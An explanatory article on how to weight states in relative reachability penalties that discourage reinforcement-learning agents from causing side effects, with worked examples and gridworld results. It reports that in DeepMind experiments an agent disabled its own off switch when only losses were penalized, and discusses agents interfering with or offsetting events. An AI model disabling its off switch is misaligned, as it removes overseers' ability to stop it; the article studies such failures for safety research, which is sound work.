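# How to weight states in reachability penalties for AI side effects

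## What a reachability penalty adds up, and where the weights sit

A reachability penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI agent's objective to discourage it from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number (the reward) after each action and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The penalty lowers the reward when an action makes some states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A team at the AI laboratory DeepMind published the best-known version, relative reachability, in 2018, and researchers still cite it. For example, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on training small models to use software tools, summarizes side-effect avoidance in reinforcement learning as a penalty for making states unreachable.

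The penalty is a sum with one term for each state of the world, so someone has to choose which states to include and how much weight to give each one. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) weighted all states equally. In their list of open problems, they acknowledged that people often value access to some states much more than others. They proposed giving each state its own weight and suggested that human feedback might supply the weights, but they did not develop the proposal further.

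### Side effects and the penalized reward

The usual example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the robot will break it by walking straight ahead. It could walk around the vase and lose a little time. In *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption of an agent's environment that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". The broken vase fits this definition. If a robot breaks eggs to make an omelette, the broken eggs are not a side effect, because it can't make the omelette without breaking them.

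If the reward mentions only the box, the robot has no reason to spare the vase, and even a second saved will tip the balance against it. The designer could write in a special fine for the vase, then another for scratched furniture, and so on, but will sooner or later forget something. A flat ban on irreversible actions covers the forgotten cases and also rules out the omelette, however much the omelette is worth. Krakovna and her co-authors therefore chose a charge that the agent can outbid. At each step the agent receives

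r − β·d

where r is the ordinary task reward, d measures how far the agent's behaviour has set the world back, and β, the penalty strength, is a single number that sets the whole penalty against the task. A short cut through the vase earns very little, so a moderate charge is enough to make the detour the better choice. The omelette earns a lot, and the cook pays the charge and breaks the eggs.

The cook is penalized for breaking eggs, however, because d does not record whether an effect was necessary. Only comparing the penalty with the reward at stake distinguishes the vase from the eggs, so the size of each penalty matters a good deal. If d is too large for broken eggs, the cook won't make an omelette, and if it is too small for broken vases, the robot will take the short cut.

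### Reachability, and what to compare it with

A state, in what follows, is one complete configuration of the agent's environment, as the designer describes it: where the robot is, whether the vase is whole, and whatever else the description includes. The reachability of state y from state x measures how easily the agent can get from one to the other when it acts as well as it can:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

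Here π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ_r lies between 0 and 1, so reachability falls as the number of steps grows. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, where N is 0, and 0 if no route exists, where N is infinite. With γ_r at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. E is the expected value, which is needed because actions may have random results, and the maximum is the highest expected value that any policy achieves.

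As γ_r approaches 1, the number of steps needed to reach y stops mattering, and R becomes the maximum probability that the agent ever reaches y. This is called undiscounted reachability. If actions have deterministic outcomes, it is 1 when the agent can still reach y and 0 when it cannot.

An undiscounted penalty applies only to irreversible changes, whereas a discounted one also applies to damage the agent can repair. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work, discussed repairable damage on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. If a broken vase takes ten steps to mend and γ_r is 0.9, the reachability of an intact vase falls to about 0.35 when the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized. Without discounting, reachability is 1 both before and after the accident, so the agent receives no penalty.

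A reachability penalty measures the loss of reachability against a baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The world also changes by itself, so comparing with the starting state instead can give the agent an incentive to interfere, which means acting to stop changes that it did not cause and was not asked to stop. Krakovna and her co-authors imagine a person eating sushi near a robot. Once the sushi is gone, every state with sushi in it is out of reach, so an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state has an incentive to take the plate away. Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing removes this incentive, because the person eats the sushi in that world too.

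An inaction baseline also depends on when the inaction begins. If it begins at the start of the episode, the agent is penalized for the same broken vase at every later step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent's last action had been "do nothing". The agent is then penalized only once for each action, and doing nothing carries no penalty.

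The stepwise version has a known weakness. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the agent has no incentive to close it before the wind knocks over a vase indoors. The paper recommends going back to inaction from the start as the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds neither baseline satisfactory. Inaction from the start permits unwanted offsetting, such as rescuing a vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break, while the stepwise baseline discourages useful offsetting, such as closing the door. The dispute is still open, but it can be separated from the question of weights, because either baseline gives the designer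 a pair of states to compare and the penalty is added up in the same way.

### Adding up the losses

Relative reachability compares the current state with the baseline by going through all the states on the designer's list, here called reference states, and averaging the losses:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of reference states and |S| is their number. For each state s, the formula subtracts the current reachability of s from its baseline reachability. The maximum with 0 sets negative differences to 0, so states that have become easier to reach don't offset states that have become harder to reach.

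Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases that the agent can break. It has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can never return to either of the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it then breaks the second vase, the stepwise formula adds another 1/4 for one more lost state.

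Counting all the states ensures that breaking a second vase increases the penalty. An older approach penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to return to a single state, typically the one it started from. The first irreversible action makes that state permanently unreachable, so breaking a second vase adds no penalty. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". It matters most for tasks like making an omelette, where the agent has to do something irreversible and would then have no reason to be careful with the rest of the kitchen.

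Neither the restriction to states nor the equal shares are essential to the method. Lindner and colleagues write the common structure of these penalties as

d = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

where x runs over some list of things worth being able to do, V_x says how well placed the agent is to do x from a given state, w_x is the weight of x in the sum, and f turns a difference into a charge. Relative reachability is the case in which each x is a state to be reached, V_x is its reachability, f keeps losses and discards gains, and every weight is 1/|S|. Putting goals in place of states gives attainable utility, the measure that Turner and his co-authors use, in which V_x is how well the agent could do on a given reward function.

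The choice of f also affects how the agent behaves. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of DeepMind's experiments, compares penalties on losses alone with penalties on any change. In one test, the agent disabled its own off switch when only losses were penalized, but left it alone when any change was. Penalizing any change can also discourage improvements that people would welcome. The calculations below count only losses.

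The weights have received less attention than f or the baseline, and equal weights remain common. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for instance, adopts the stepwise baseline and defines its penalty as a plain average of the negative changes. Giving every state a weight of 1/|S| is one of indefinitely many options. The older approach just described puts a weight of 1 on the starting state and 0 on everything else, so the sum measures only whether the agent can get back to where it began. Krakovna and colleagues make this connection in their 2020 paper. They treat the weights as probabilities over future tasks, and in the older approach the return to the starting state is the only task with a probability above zero. A designer who moves from that approach to relative reachability in effect spreads the same total weight evenly over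 all the states.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as a penalty on actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach "desirable states". But with uniform weights, the formula does not distinguish desirable states from any others. A state with the vase in pieces on the floor counts as much as one with the vase on its table.

### A room with a vase and a gas valve

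A small example, set in an invented room, helps show what the weights do. Its numbers come from counting under the room's rules, not from an experiment.

A robot can move freely among four positions in a room that contains a vase and a gas valve. The vase is either intact or permanently broken. The valve has three possible states. It can be shut but still openable, open with the room permanently filled with gas, or permanently welded shut. The robot can break the vase whatever the valve's state, and it can open or weld an openable valve whether or not the vase is broken. Neither gas nor a broken vase restricts the robot's movement. Only the robot's actions change the room, every action is deterministic, and reachability is undiscounted.

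Two conditions of the vase, three of the valve and four positions make 24 states:

| | Valve openable | Room full of gas | Valve welded shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 4 states | 4 states | 4 states |
| Vase broken | 4 states | 4 states | 4 states |

At the start the vase is intact and the valve openable, and from there the robot can reach all 24.

Now the robot breaks the vase. Had it done nothing instead, it would still be in the starting state, so the baseline gives every one of the 24 states a reachability of 1. From the state it is actually in, the 12 states in the bottom row are still reachable and the 12 in the top row are gone for good. The losses add up to 12, and with uniform weights

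d = 12/24 = 0.5

On the next step, the robot moves away from the broken pieces. The vase is now broken in the stepwise baseline too, so the same 12 states are reachable from both the baseline and the current state, and the penalty is 0.

Replacing the uniform weights with any weights w_s that add up to 1 changes only the last line of the calculation. The robot still loses access to the 12 states with an intact vase, and the penalty is the sum of their weights. Uniform weights, the default when nobody has expressed a view, make that sum 0.5. The designer might instead give those states a combined weight of 0.1 if the vase hardly matters, or 0.9 if it is an heirloom. If all the weight is on the starting state, which is one of the 12, the penalty is 1.

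### The list, the weights and the strength

The designer of a reachability penalty makes three decisions that are easy to confuse: which states to list, what weight w_s to give each one, and how large to make β.

The list of states comes first because the weights can only apply to differences it includes. If the designer had described the room only by the robot's position and the valve, there would be 12 states instead of 24, and a room with a whole vase would be the same state as a room with a broken one. Breaking the vase would then add no penalty, whatever the weights or β. The opposite mistake is a description so detailed that no state ever recurs. The host of AXRP gave the example of a robot that would have to return every air molecule to its old position, and Krakovna agreed that the description should stay at the level of things that matter to people.

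The penalty strength β, which Turner, Lindner and their co-authors write as λ, multiplies the whole penalty. Suppose that knocking over the vase saves the robot time worth 2 units of reward. With uniform weights, the penalty for the accident is 0.5β, so the robot takes the detour once β is above 4. If the 12 intact-vase states weigh only 0.1 in total, β has to exceed 20. When the vase is the only thing the robot can damage, a low weight has the same effect as a low β, and a designer could use either to correct the other. This no longer works when the robot can do two different kinds of damage, because doubling β doubles both penalties and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. That ratio is set by the list of states and their weights.

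The fraction 1/|S| keeps d between 0 and 1 and gives every state the same weight. Adjusting β could handle the scaling just as well. In the simplest version that Krakovna describes, the penalty is a count of the states cut off, and in the room, a count of 12 with β at 1 gives the same penalty as an average of 0.5 with β at 24. But no value of β can make the states' weights unequal.

It is less clear how far the weights and the list can substitute for each other. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that human preferences could enter through either, and that she expected them to enter mainly through the description of states. She thought that if the description used features people care about, separate weights might be unnecessary, but she was not sure this would hold in practice and wanted someone to test it.

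## Counting every state equally

The simplest reason to weight all states equally is that nobody then has to supply the weights. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the revised version of the relative reachability paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) name three kinds of work they wanted to spare the designer: penalizing each possible disruption by hand, defining disruptions through a list of chosen features, and correcting the reward by trial and error. They accept that such methods can be good enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but doubt that the methods will scale, because more complex and varied environments need more human input.

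Krakovna and colleagues had a similar doubt about teaching an agent through demonstrations or feedback. People can supervise the agent only in some settings, and it has to generalize to the rest. How well it does so depends on how varied the supervised settings were, which is hard to measure. They expected a built-in penalty to be more robust than supervision, though they did not test this, and thought the two could also work together.

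### When the designer is wrong about value

A designer who weights states by their value can misjudge that value. Suppose the designer of the robot in the room mistakes an heirloom vase for a cheap ornament and gives the 12 states in which it is intact a combined weight of 0.1. If the short cut is again worth 2 units of reward, the robot will break the vase at any β between 4 and 20, a range in which uniform weights would have protected it. With a combined weight of 0, no value of β could protect the vase.

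The argument generalizes to losing k states. If the weights add up to 1, the k states with the lowest weights have a combined weight of at most k/|S|, with equality only when all the weights are equal. So if a designer has no idea which k states will turn out to matter, uniform weights give the highest guaranteed penalty for losing them. However, the guarantee can be very small. For a single state, it is 1/24 in the room and one millionth in a world with a million states. It also measures damage by the number of states lost, an assumption that a critic of uniform weights would question.

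Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, gave the most explicit argument for keeping human values out of the measure. In 2018 he listed requirements for impact measures, the broader class of penalties on an agent's effects that includes reachability penalties. One requirement was that the measure be value-agnostic, meaning that it can be calculated without information about what people want. His example of a measure that qualifies was the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible, which weights every state equally. He contrasted it with a neural network that scores how much bad change has occurred between two states, which does not qualify.

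Turner's first reason was that designers want an impact measure in case their attempts to give the agent the right values fail. If the measure depends on a learned model of those values, one error can make both fail. Using the model only in part reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because any error in the model is also an error in the measure. His other reason was that a measure that reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones would solve the whole problem of giving an agent human values, since an agent that only optimized that measure would already behave as people want.

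The strategic argument is strongest when the weights and the task reward come from the same people or the same data. If they come from separate sources, an error in one may not appear in the other. The practical argument applies to a complete account of good and bad, but a designer who only doubles the weight of states with an intact vase claims to know far less.

Uniform weights fail another of Turner's requirements, that a measure should give roughly the same answer however the designer describes the world. The share of states lost depends on the designer's list of states, so the designer's judgement about what matters can affect the result even when every weight is the same.

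In July 2020 Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. He did not say what was wrong with value-agnosticism in particular, so the note does not refute either argument. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had already doubted that a measure with no knowledge of values could rule out human extinction and still leave AI systems useful.

### A theorem about counting options

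Economists have studied a closely related question about people, which is when one set of options offers more freedom of choice than another. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proved that counting the options is the only ranking that satisfies three plausible conditions. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey, sets out these conditions, or axioms. In its notation, A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means it offers more, and A ~ B means the two offer the same amount.

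- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Simple expansion monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- **Strong independence:** if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

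The theorem also assumes that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms puts A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

The proof starts from single options. Take four options a, b, c and d. The first axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The first axiom also gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}, so {a, b} ~ {c, d} even though the two pairs share no option. Repeating the argument shows that all sets of three are equal, then all sets of four, and so on. For sets of different sizes, the second axiom gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since all pairs are equal and all sets of three are equal, any three options offer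 more freedom than any two.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find which one produced the result. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all sets are equal. If, in addition, removing a shared option no longer has to preserve the ranking, freedom can also rise with the number of options up to some ceiling and then stay flat. All of these rankings still treat the options as interchangeable. Foster concluded that the key axiom is the first, which makes all single options equal.

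He also rewrote the theorem as a statement about sums. Each option contributes 1 if it is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the amount of freedom is the unweighted total. He suggested that without the first axiom, each option might have its own weight. Barberà and colleagues describe a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy that derives such a weighted sum in a different way. It requires that adding options always increases freedom, and that redistributing the same options among several people cannot give all of them more freedom.

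The theorem applies to reachability only by analogy, because these economists were writing about people choosing from sets of options. The analogy is close when reachability is undiscounted and actions are deterministic. The states that an agent can still reach then form a set, and if an action only removes states from it, the uniform penalty is the number removed divided by |S|. Ranking actions by penalty is then equivalent to ranking the remaining sets by size. Foster's weighted sum corresponds to giving each state its own w_s. Discounting or random outcomes make a state only partly available. Foster conjectured, but did not prove, that a version of the theorem holds for options that belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1.

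The two ways of counting differ when an action makes some states reachable and others unreachable. If the agent gains access to one state and loses access to another, the number of reachable states stays the same, but relative reachability imposes a penalty of 1/|S| for the loss, which the gain does not offset. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over future states. An agent that replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase could have as much empowerment as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply.

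### Bad options and duplicates

The axioms are less convincing when some options are much better than others. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of going home from the office when he may only hop on one leg, or when he may only walk. Each case offers one option, so the first axiom makes them equal. Sen thought it absurd to say that he had as much effective freedom in the first case as in the second, since he would rather walk. He also objected to the second axiom, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Equal weights similarly treat access to a state where the room is full of gas as worth as much as access to one where the air is clean.

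Duplicates are also a problem because, as Barberà and colleagues note, several similar options may not offer as much freedom as the same number of distinct ones. If one person can borrow only a novel and another only a cookbook, the first axiom implies that they are equally free. If both can then also borrow a second printing of the cookbook, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free, although the first person can choose between a novel and a cookbook and the second only between two copies of the same recipes. Reachability has the same problem, because states that differ only in a trivial detail each receive a full share of the weight.

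Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". The survey, which Pattanaik co-wrote, confirms that they were among the many who found it too naive.

A tempting compromise is to keep all single options equal and leave out only the options that no sensible person would want. Jones and Sugden, whose work the survey also covers, proved that this combination is inconsistent. They call an option significant if some reasonable person in the same position would strictly prefer it to everything else available. Suppose that adding a significant option always increases freedom, that adding an insignificant one never changes it, and that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then:

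1. {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is a significant addition.
2. {hop} ~ {walk}, by the first axiom.
3. {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is an insignificant addition.

Together these imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself. By analogy, a designer who drops states from the penalty because nobody would want them has given up the principle that all single states are equally worth keeping.

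The harm of having a bad option also depends on who chooses. A person can usually ignore a bad option, so having it does little harm. Foster considers a person whose mortal enemy will choose from the set instead, and notes that extra options can then only hurt. A reachability penalty preserves the states that the agent can reach, and the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal, so keeping a bad state reachable is more harmful than leaving a person an option they would never choose.

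Counting is still reasonable when no other information is available. Foster reads the theorem as an answer to how to measure freedom with unrealistically little information. If the options really are indistinguishable, there is no point in objecting that a count ignores their quality. Once information about quality is available, he argues, anyone who wants to ignore it has to explain why. Turner's argument that a single failure could disable both the reward and the penalty is one possible explanation, because a designer can have information about value and still not trust it enough to base a safeguard on it.

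### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested uniform weights in gridworlds, which are small grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agent used tabular Q-learning, in which it keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates the table as it learns. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 and stayed at 0 for the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

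The Box world is the most informative about weights. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back, but will then be on the other side of the box.

Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, so the older penalty, which depends only on that state, is at its maximum of 1 either way. The agent with this penalty scored 0, as did an agent with no penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than the other route does. In effect, the experiment compared putting all the weight on one state with weighting every state equally, and equal weighting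 clearly did better.

Two other worlds, Sushi and Vase, test for the interference and offsetting described earlier, and their results are more informative about the baseline than about the weights. In the Sushi world, relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state and nearly 1 with either inaction baseline. In the Vase world, it scored 0 when it used discounting and a baseline of inaction from the start, but performed well with the stepwise baseline. The weights were uniform throughout, so they cannot explain these differences.

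Although the weights were uniform, the method still needed human input to choose β. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected the designer's true preferences, including whether the agent had acted safely. Choosing β therefore required someone to know already which behaviour was right. The results show how uniform weights can perform with a well-chosen β, but a designer in an unfamiliar environment might not have a score like this to guide the choice.

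The agent also did not know all the states from the start. It initially treated every state as unreachable from every other, and learned the routes between them from its own moves. A state it had never encountered had a reachability of 0 from both the baseline and the current state, so that state added nothing to the penalty. In practice, the uniform weights applied only to states the agent had encountered.

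### Goals drawn at random

Turner and colleagues relied even less on information about values. Their attainable utility penalty uses auxiliary reward functions, which they generated by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. They expected this to work because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and broken factory equipment interferes with making every product that requires it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too, even if the designers have not yet specified it.

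The experiments tested the idea in five gridworlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a performance score that the agent could not see.

One version of the agent learned from experience over 6,000 episodes, the first 4,000 with purely random exploration. By default it had 30 auxiliary reward functions, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials. It achieved the best outcome in every world except the one with the off switch. A second version used the same learned values and a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead, and it succeeded in all five worlds.

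The researchers varied the number of auxiliary reward functions and found that five were enough. They took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others. Without that correlation, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to discourage the side effect.

A few reward functions can be enough, as the room example shows. If the robot plans for the long run, it can go to whichever reachable state a reward function rates highest and stay there. Breaking the vase makes the robot worse off on that function only if the top-rated state has an intact vase, which has a probability of one half when the ratings are random. With five independent functions, the chance that breaking the vase affects at least one is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%.

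However, the effect may be small. The highest of 24 random ratings is 24/25 on average, and the highest of 12 is 12/13, so breaking the vase lowers what the robot can attain by less than 0.04 on average. Relative reachability with uniform weights gives a penalty of 0.5 for the same accident. To deter it equally well, a penalty based on the average loss over random reward functions would need a strength more than 13 times as large. Choosing reward functions without regard to value therefore differs from weighting every state equally, though neither uses information about what people want.

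Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability in the five worlds. It passed the crate, person and pallet tests but failed the off-switch and vase tests. They attributed the off-switch failure to penalizing only losses, and the vase failure to using inaction from the start as the baseline. Variants of their own penalty support this explanation, since the one that penalized only losses also failed the off-switch test and the one with the inaction baseline also failed the vase test. They predicted that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on any change, but they did not test that combination. The two failures are therefore weak evidence against uniform weights.

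Neither team tried unequal weights within relative reachability, so the experiments don't show how equal weights compare with weights based on what people value. The Box result shows only that equal weights can work better than putting all the weight on one state. The worlds also suited a penalty on lost states, because the harmful act, pushing a box into a corner, was also the one that made more states unreachable. None of the worlds contained a disaster that a careful agent ought to make unreachable, such as a gas-filled room, so the experiments could not test whether equal weights would discourage an agent from preventing one.

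## What goes wrong when every state counts equally

The gridworld experiments left out cases like the gas valve. If the robot opens the valve, it can still reach only the 8 states with gas. It has lost the other 16 of the room's 24 states, so with uniform weights the penalty is 16/24, or about 0.67. If it welds the valve shut instead, it can still reach only the 8 states with a welded valve, so the penalty is the same. Breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.5. Uniform weights therefore penalize the disaster more than breaking the vase, but they penalize making the disaster impossible as much as causing it.

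### The price of preventing a disaster

Half of the penalty for welding, 8/24, is a charge for no longer being able to fill the room with gas. The other half is for the 8 states in which the valve is still openable, which the robot gives up whichever act it chooses. If W is the combined weight of the 8 states in one column of the table, that shared half cancels:

(penalty for opening) − (penalty for welding) = W(welded) − W(gas)

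Uniform weights give every column 1/3, so the difference is 0, and β can't create one because it multiplies both penalties.

Suppose the valve rattles and the owner asks the robot to stop the noise. Either opening the valve all the way or welding it would stop the noise. Both acts bring the same reward and the same penalty, so if each step slightly reduces the robot's reward and opening the valve takes one step less, the robot will open it and fill the room with gas. A large enough β will keep the robot away from the valve, but no β will make it prefer welding to opening.

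The same oddity occurs in the two-vase world that Krakovna and colleagues used to illustrate their measure. Breaking the first vase makes two states unreachable, and one of them is the state with only the second vase broken, so half of the penalty is for losing the chance to break the other vase instead. This does no harm there because it only increases the penalty for a bad act, but in the valve example it increases the penalty for a good one.

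A penalty meant to protect people ends up protecting access to a gas-filled room because its formula measures only what the agent can reach, with no term for what people can reach, and the gas doesn't stop the robot from moving around. A person in the room who is overcome by gas can't reach anything, while a welded valve leaves most of that person's plans intact.

The inaction baseline helps only when somebody else takes the safety measure. The room's rules let only the robot change things, but suppose a plumber could come in and weld the valve. The valve would be welded in the baseline too, so the robot would get no penalty and have no reason to stop the plumber. If the robot welds the valve itself, its penalty is 0.67, which discourages it from making the room safe.

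Krakovna and colleagues objected to simple distance measures, which score how different two states are, partly because they would penalize an agent as much for preventing an irreversible event as for causing it. Relative reachability avoids this problem if the agent can prevent the event without losing access to any state reachable from the baseline. Suppose a worn pipe is about to fill the room with gas, so the baseline is a gas-filled room from which only 8 states are reachable. If the robot can hold off the leak and keep the valve openable, all 8 are still reachable and the penalty is 0. But if only welding will stop the leak, the robot loses access to those 8 states and the penalty is 8/24, or 0.33. That penalty is entirely for lost access to gas, and the robot would receive no penalty for standing by while the room fills.

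A side-effect penalty isn't meant to encourage good deeds, so a defender of uniform weights could fairly say that an owner who wants the valve welded should offer a reward for it. That covers the case where the owner thought of the valve in advance, but not the case of the rattling valve, where the robot is rewarded for silence and has to choose between two irreversible ways of getting it.

The penalty for the disaster also depends on how much damage the robot has already done. In the original room, without the leak, 12 states are reachable once the vase is broken, and opening the valve then leaves 4. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for opening the valve is therefore 8/24, or 0.33. That is half the penalty for opening it before the vase was broken, and less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

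### Details that nobody cares about

The count also depends on differences that have no importance to anyone. Suppose that the designer's description of the room records how the vase broke. There are n possible patterns of shards, each of them permanent, and the robot can choose the pattern by the way it hits the vase. The vase now has n + 1 conditions instead of two, so the room has 12(n + 1) states. After breaking the vase in one particular pattern, the robot can't reach the 12 states with an intact vase, and it can't reach the 12 states that go with each of the other n − 1 patterns either. It has lost 12n states in all, so

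d = 12n / (12(n + 1)) = n/(n + 1)

With one pattern, this is the familiar 0.5. With nine patterns, it is 0.9, of which the intact vase accounts for only 0.1. The other 0.8 comes from the eight debris patterns that the robot can no longer produce.

The penalty for opening the valve is still 0.67, because doing so removes two of the three columns however many rows the table has. With two shard patterns, breaking the vase gets the same penalty as filling the room with gas, and with three or more it gets a larger one. The penalty for breaking the vase grows only because the designer has described the floor in more detail, since neither the vase's value nor the danger of the gas has changed.

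If the robot can't control how the vase breaks, extra detail has the opposite effect on the size of the penalties. Say that each pattern comes up with probability 1/n. Before the accident, a state with a given pattern then has a reachability of only 1/n, so losing it adds only 1/n to the sum. The intact states still add 1 each, but each now has a weight of only 1/(12(n + 1)). The same counting as before gives these penalties:

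| Shard patterns | Robot chooses pattern: break vase | Robot chooses pattern: open valve | Random pattern: break vase | Random pattern: open valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

So a finer description of the shards can push the penalty for the vase towards 1 or towards 0, depending on how well the robot aims. In both versions, the penalty for the vase is higher than the penalty for the gas.

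Not every irrelevant detail causes trouble. If the room has a lamp with m settings that the robot can change at any time, there are 24m states, breaking the vase removes 12m of them, and the penalty is still 0.5. The lamp multiplies the lost states and the remaining states by the same number, which then cancels. The robot's position works in the same way. Counting only the six combinations of vase and valve would give 3/6 for the vase and 4/6 for the valve, the same as counting all 24 states. (With discounting the match is only approximate, since resetting the lamp takes time.)

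The cancellation works only if the detail exists everywhere. Suppose a gas-filled room can have nine different concentrations of gas and the robot can switch freely among them. The valve and the gas now have 11 possible conditions, each with 8 states, which makes 88 states. Opening the valve leaves the nine gassy conditions reachable and removes the other two, so the penalty is 2/11, or 0.18. Welding the valve removes ten of the 11, for a penalty of 0.91. A disaster gets a small penalty if it leaves the robot many reachable states, and here the penalty for preventing the disaster is five times as large.

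Irreversible details distort the sum even when they are available everywhere. If the floor has ten spots that the robot can permanently scuff, scuffing the first removes half of all the states, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. The second scuff removes half of the remaining states, for a penalty of 0.25. After all ten scuffs, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.5/2^10, or less than 0.0005. If the short cut is worth 2 units of reward, as before, the robot will spare the vase at the start if β is above 4, but after ten scuffs only if β is above 4,096. Counting all the states was supposed to give the agent a reason to stay careful after its first irreversible act. It still does, but each scuff halves the penalty for breaking the vase.

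Any real robot leaves many such marks as it wears down the floor and disturbs the dust. A designer can try to drop or merge states that differ only in such details, but first has to know which details don't matter.

### A bucket of water

In the short post *Reversible changes* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this knowledge can't come from the physical facts. In his example, a robot has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. In front of the pool stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot would get across fastest by running straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

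Whether the robot can undo this depends on what counts as undoing it. If only the rough quantity of water matters, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If the exact balance of salts matters, it can restore that with a lot of difficult work. If the exact molecules matter, it can't recover them. Armstrong then considers three cases. In the first, the bucket just holds water. In the second, someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process. In the third, the water is from the last bath that the owner's late husband took.

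The water, the pool and everything the robot can do with them can be the same in all three cases. A penalty that uses only those facts will then have the same value d each time. The robot kicks a bucket if the time it saves is worth more than βd, so it will kick all three buckets or none.

Armstrong added a note to the post explaining why sparing them all, which may look safe, fails as a general policy. He argues that almost every action is irreversible in some respect, and that any action ruins some possible goal. A robot that avoided everything that might do large and irreparable harm to some goal would never do anything. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and there is something to gain, and both conditions are judgements about human values. He concludes that a measure of impact has to include some human preferences.

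A strict ban on ruining any possible goal would forbid every action, since every action ruins some possible goal. Relative reachability only penalizes the average loss of reachability over many states, so an action that ruins a few obscure goals may get a very small penalty. This lets the robot act again, but it doesn't help it tell the buckets apart, because an average low enough to let it kick the ordinary bucket is also low enough to let it kick the widow's.

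Krakovna replied that a designer can distinguish the cases in two ways. The designer can use β to reflect the value of the water relative to the task, setting it low if the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, so that the robot runs through. The designer can also reflect the value of the water in its own right by weighting either states or the reward functions of an attainable utility penalty. She added that the robot might not need instructions for such weights, because it could infer some preferences from how people had arranged things before it arrived. She saw no need for an impact measure to be value-agnostic as long as it required less information about preferences than learning human values in full. Armstrong agreed with all of this.

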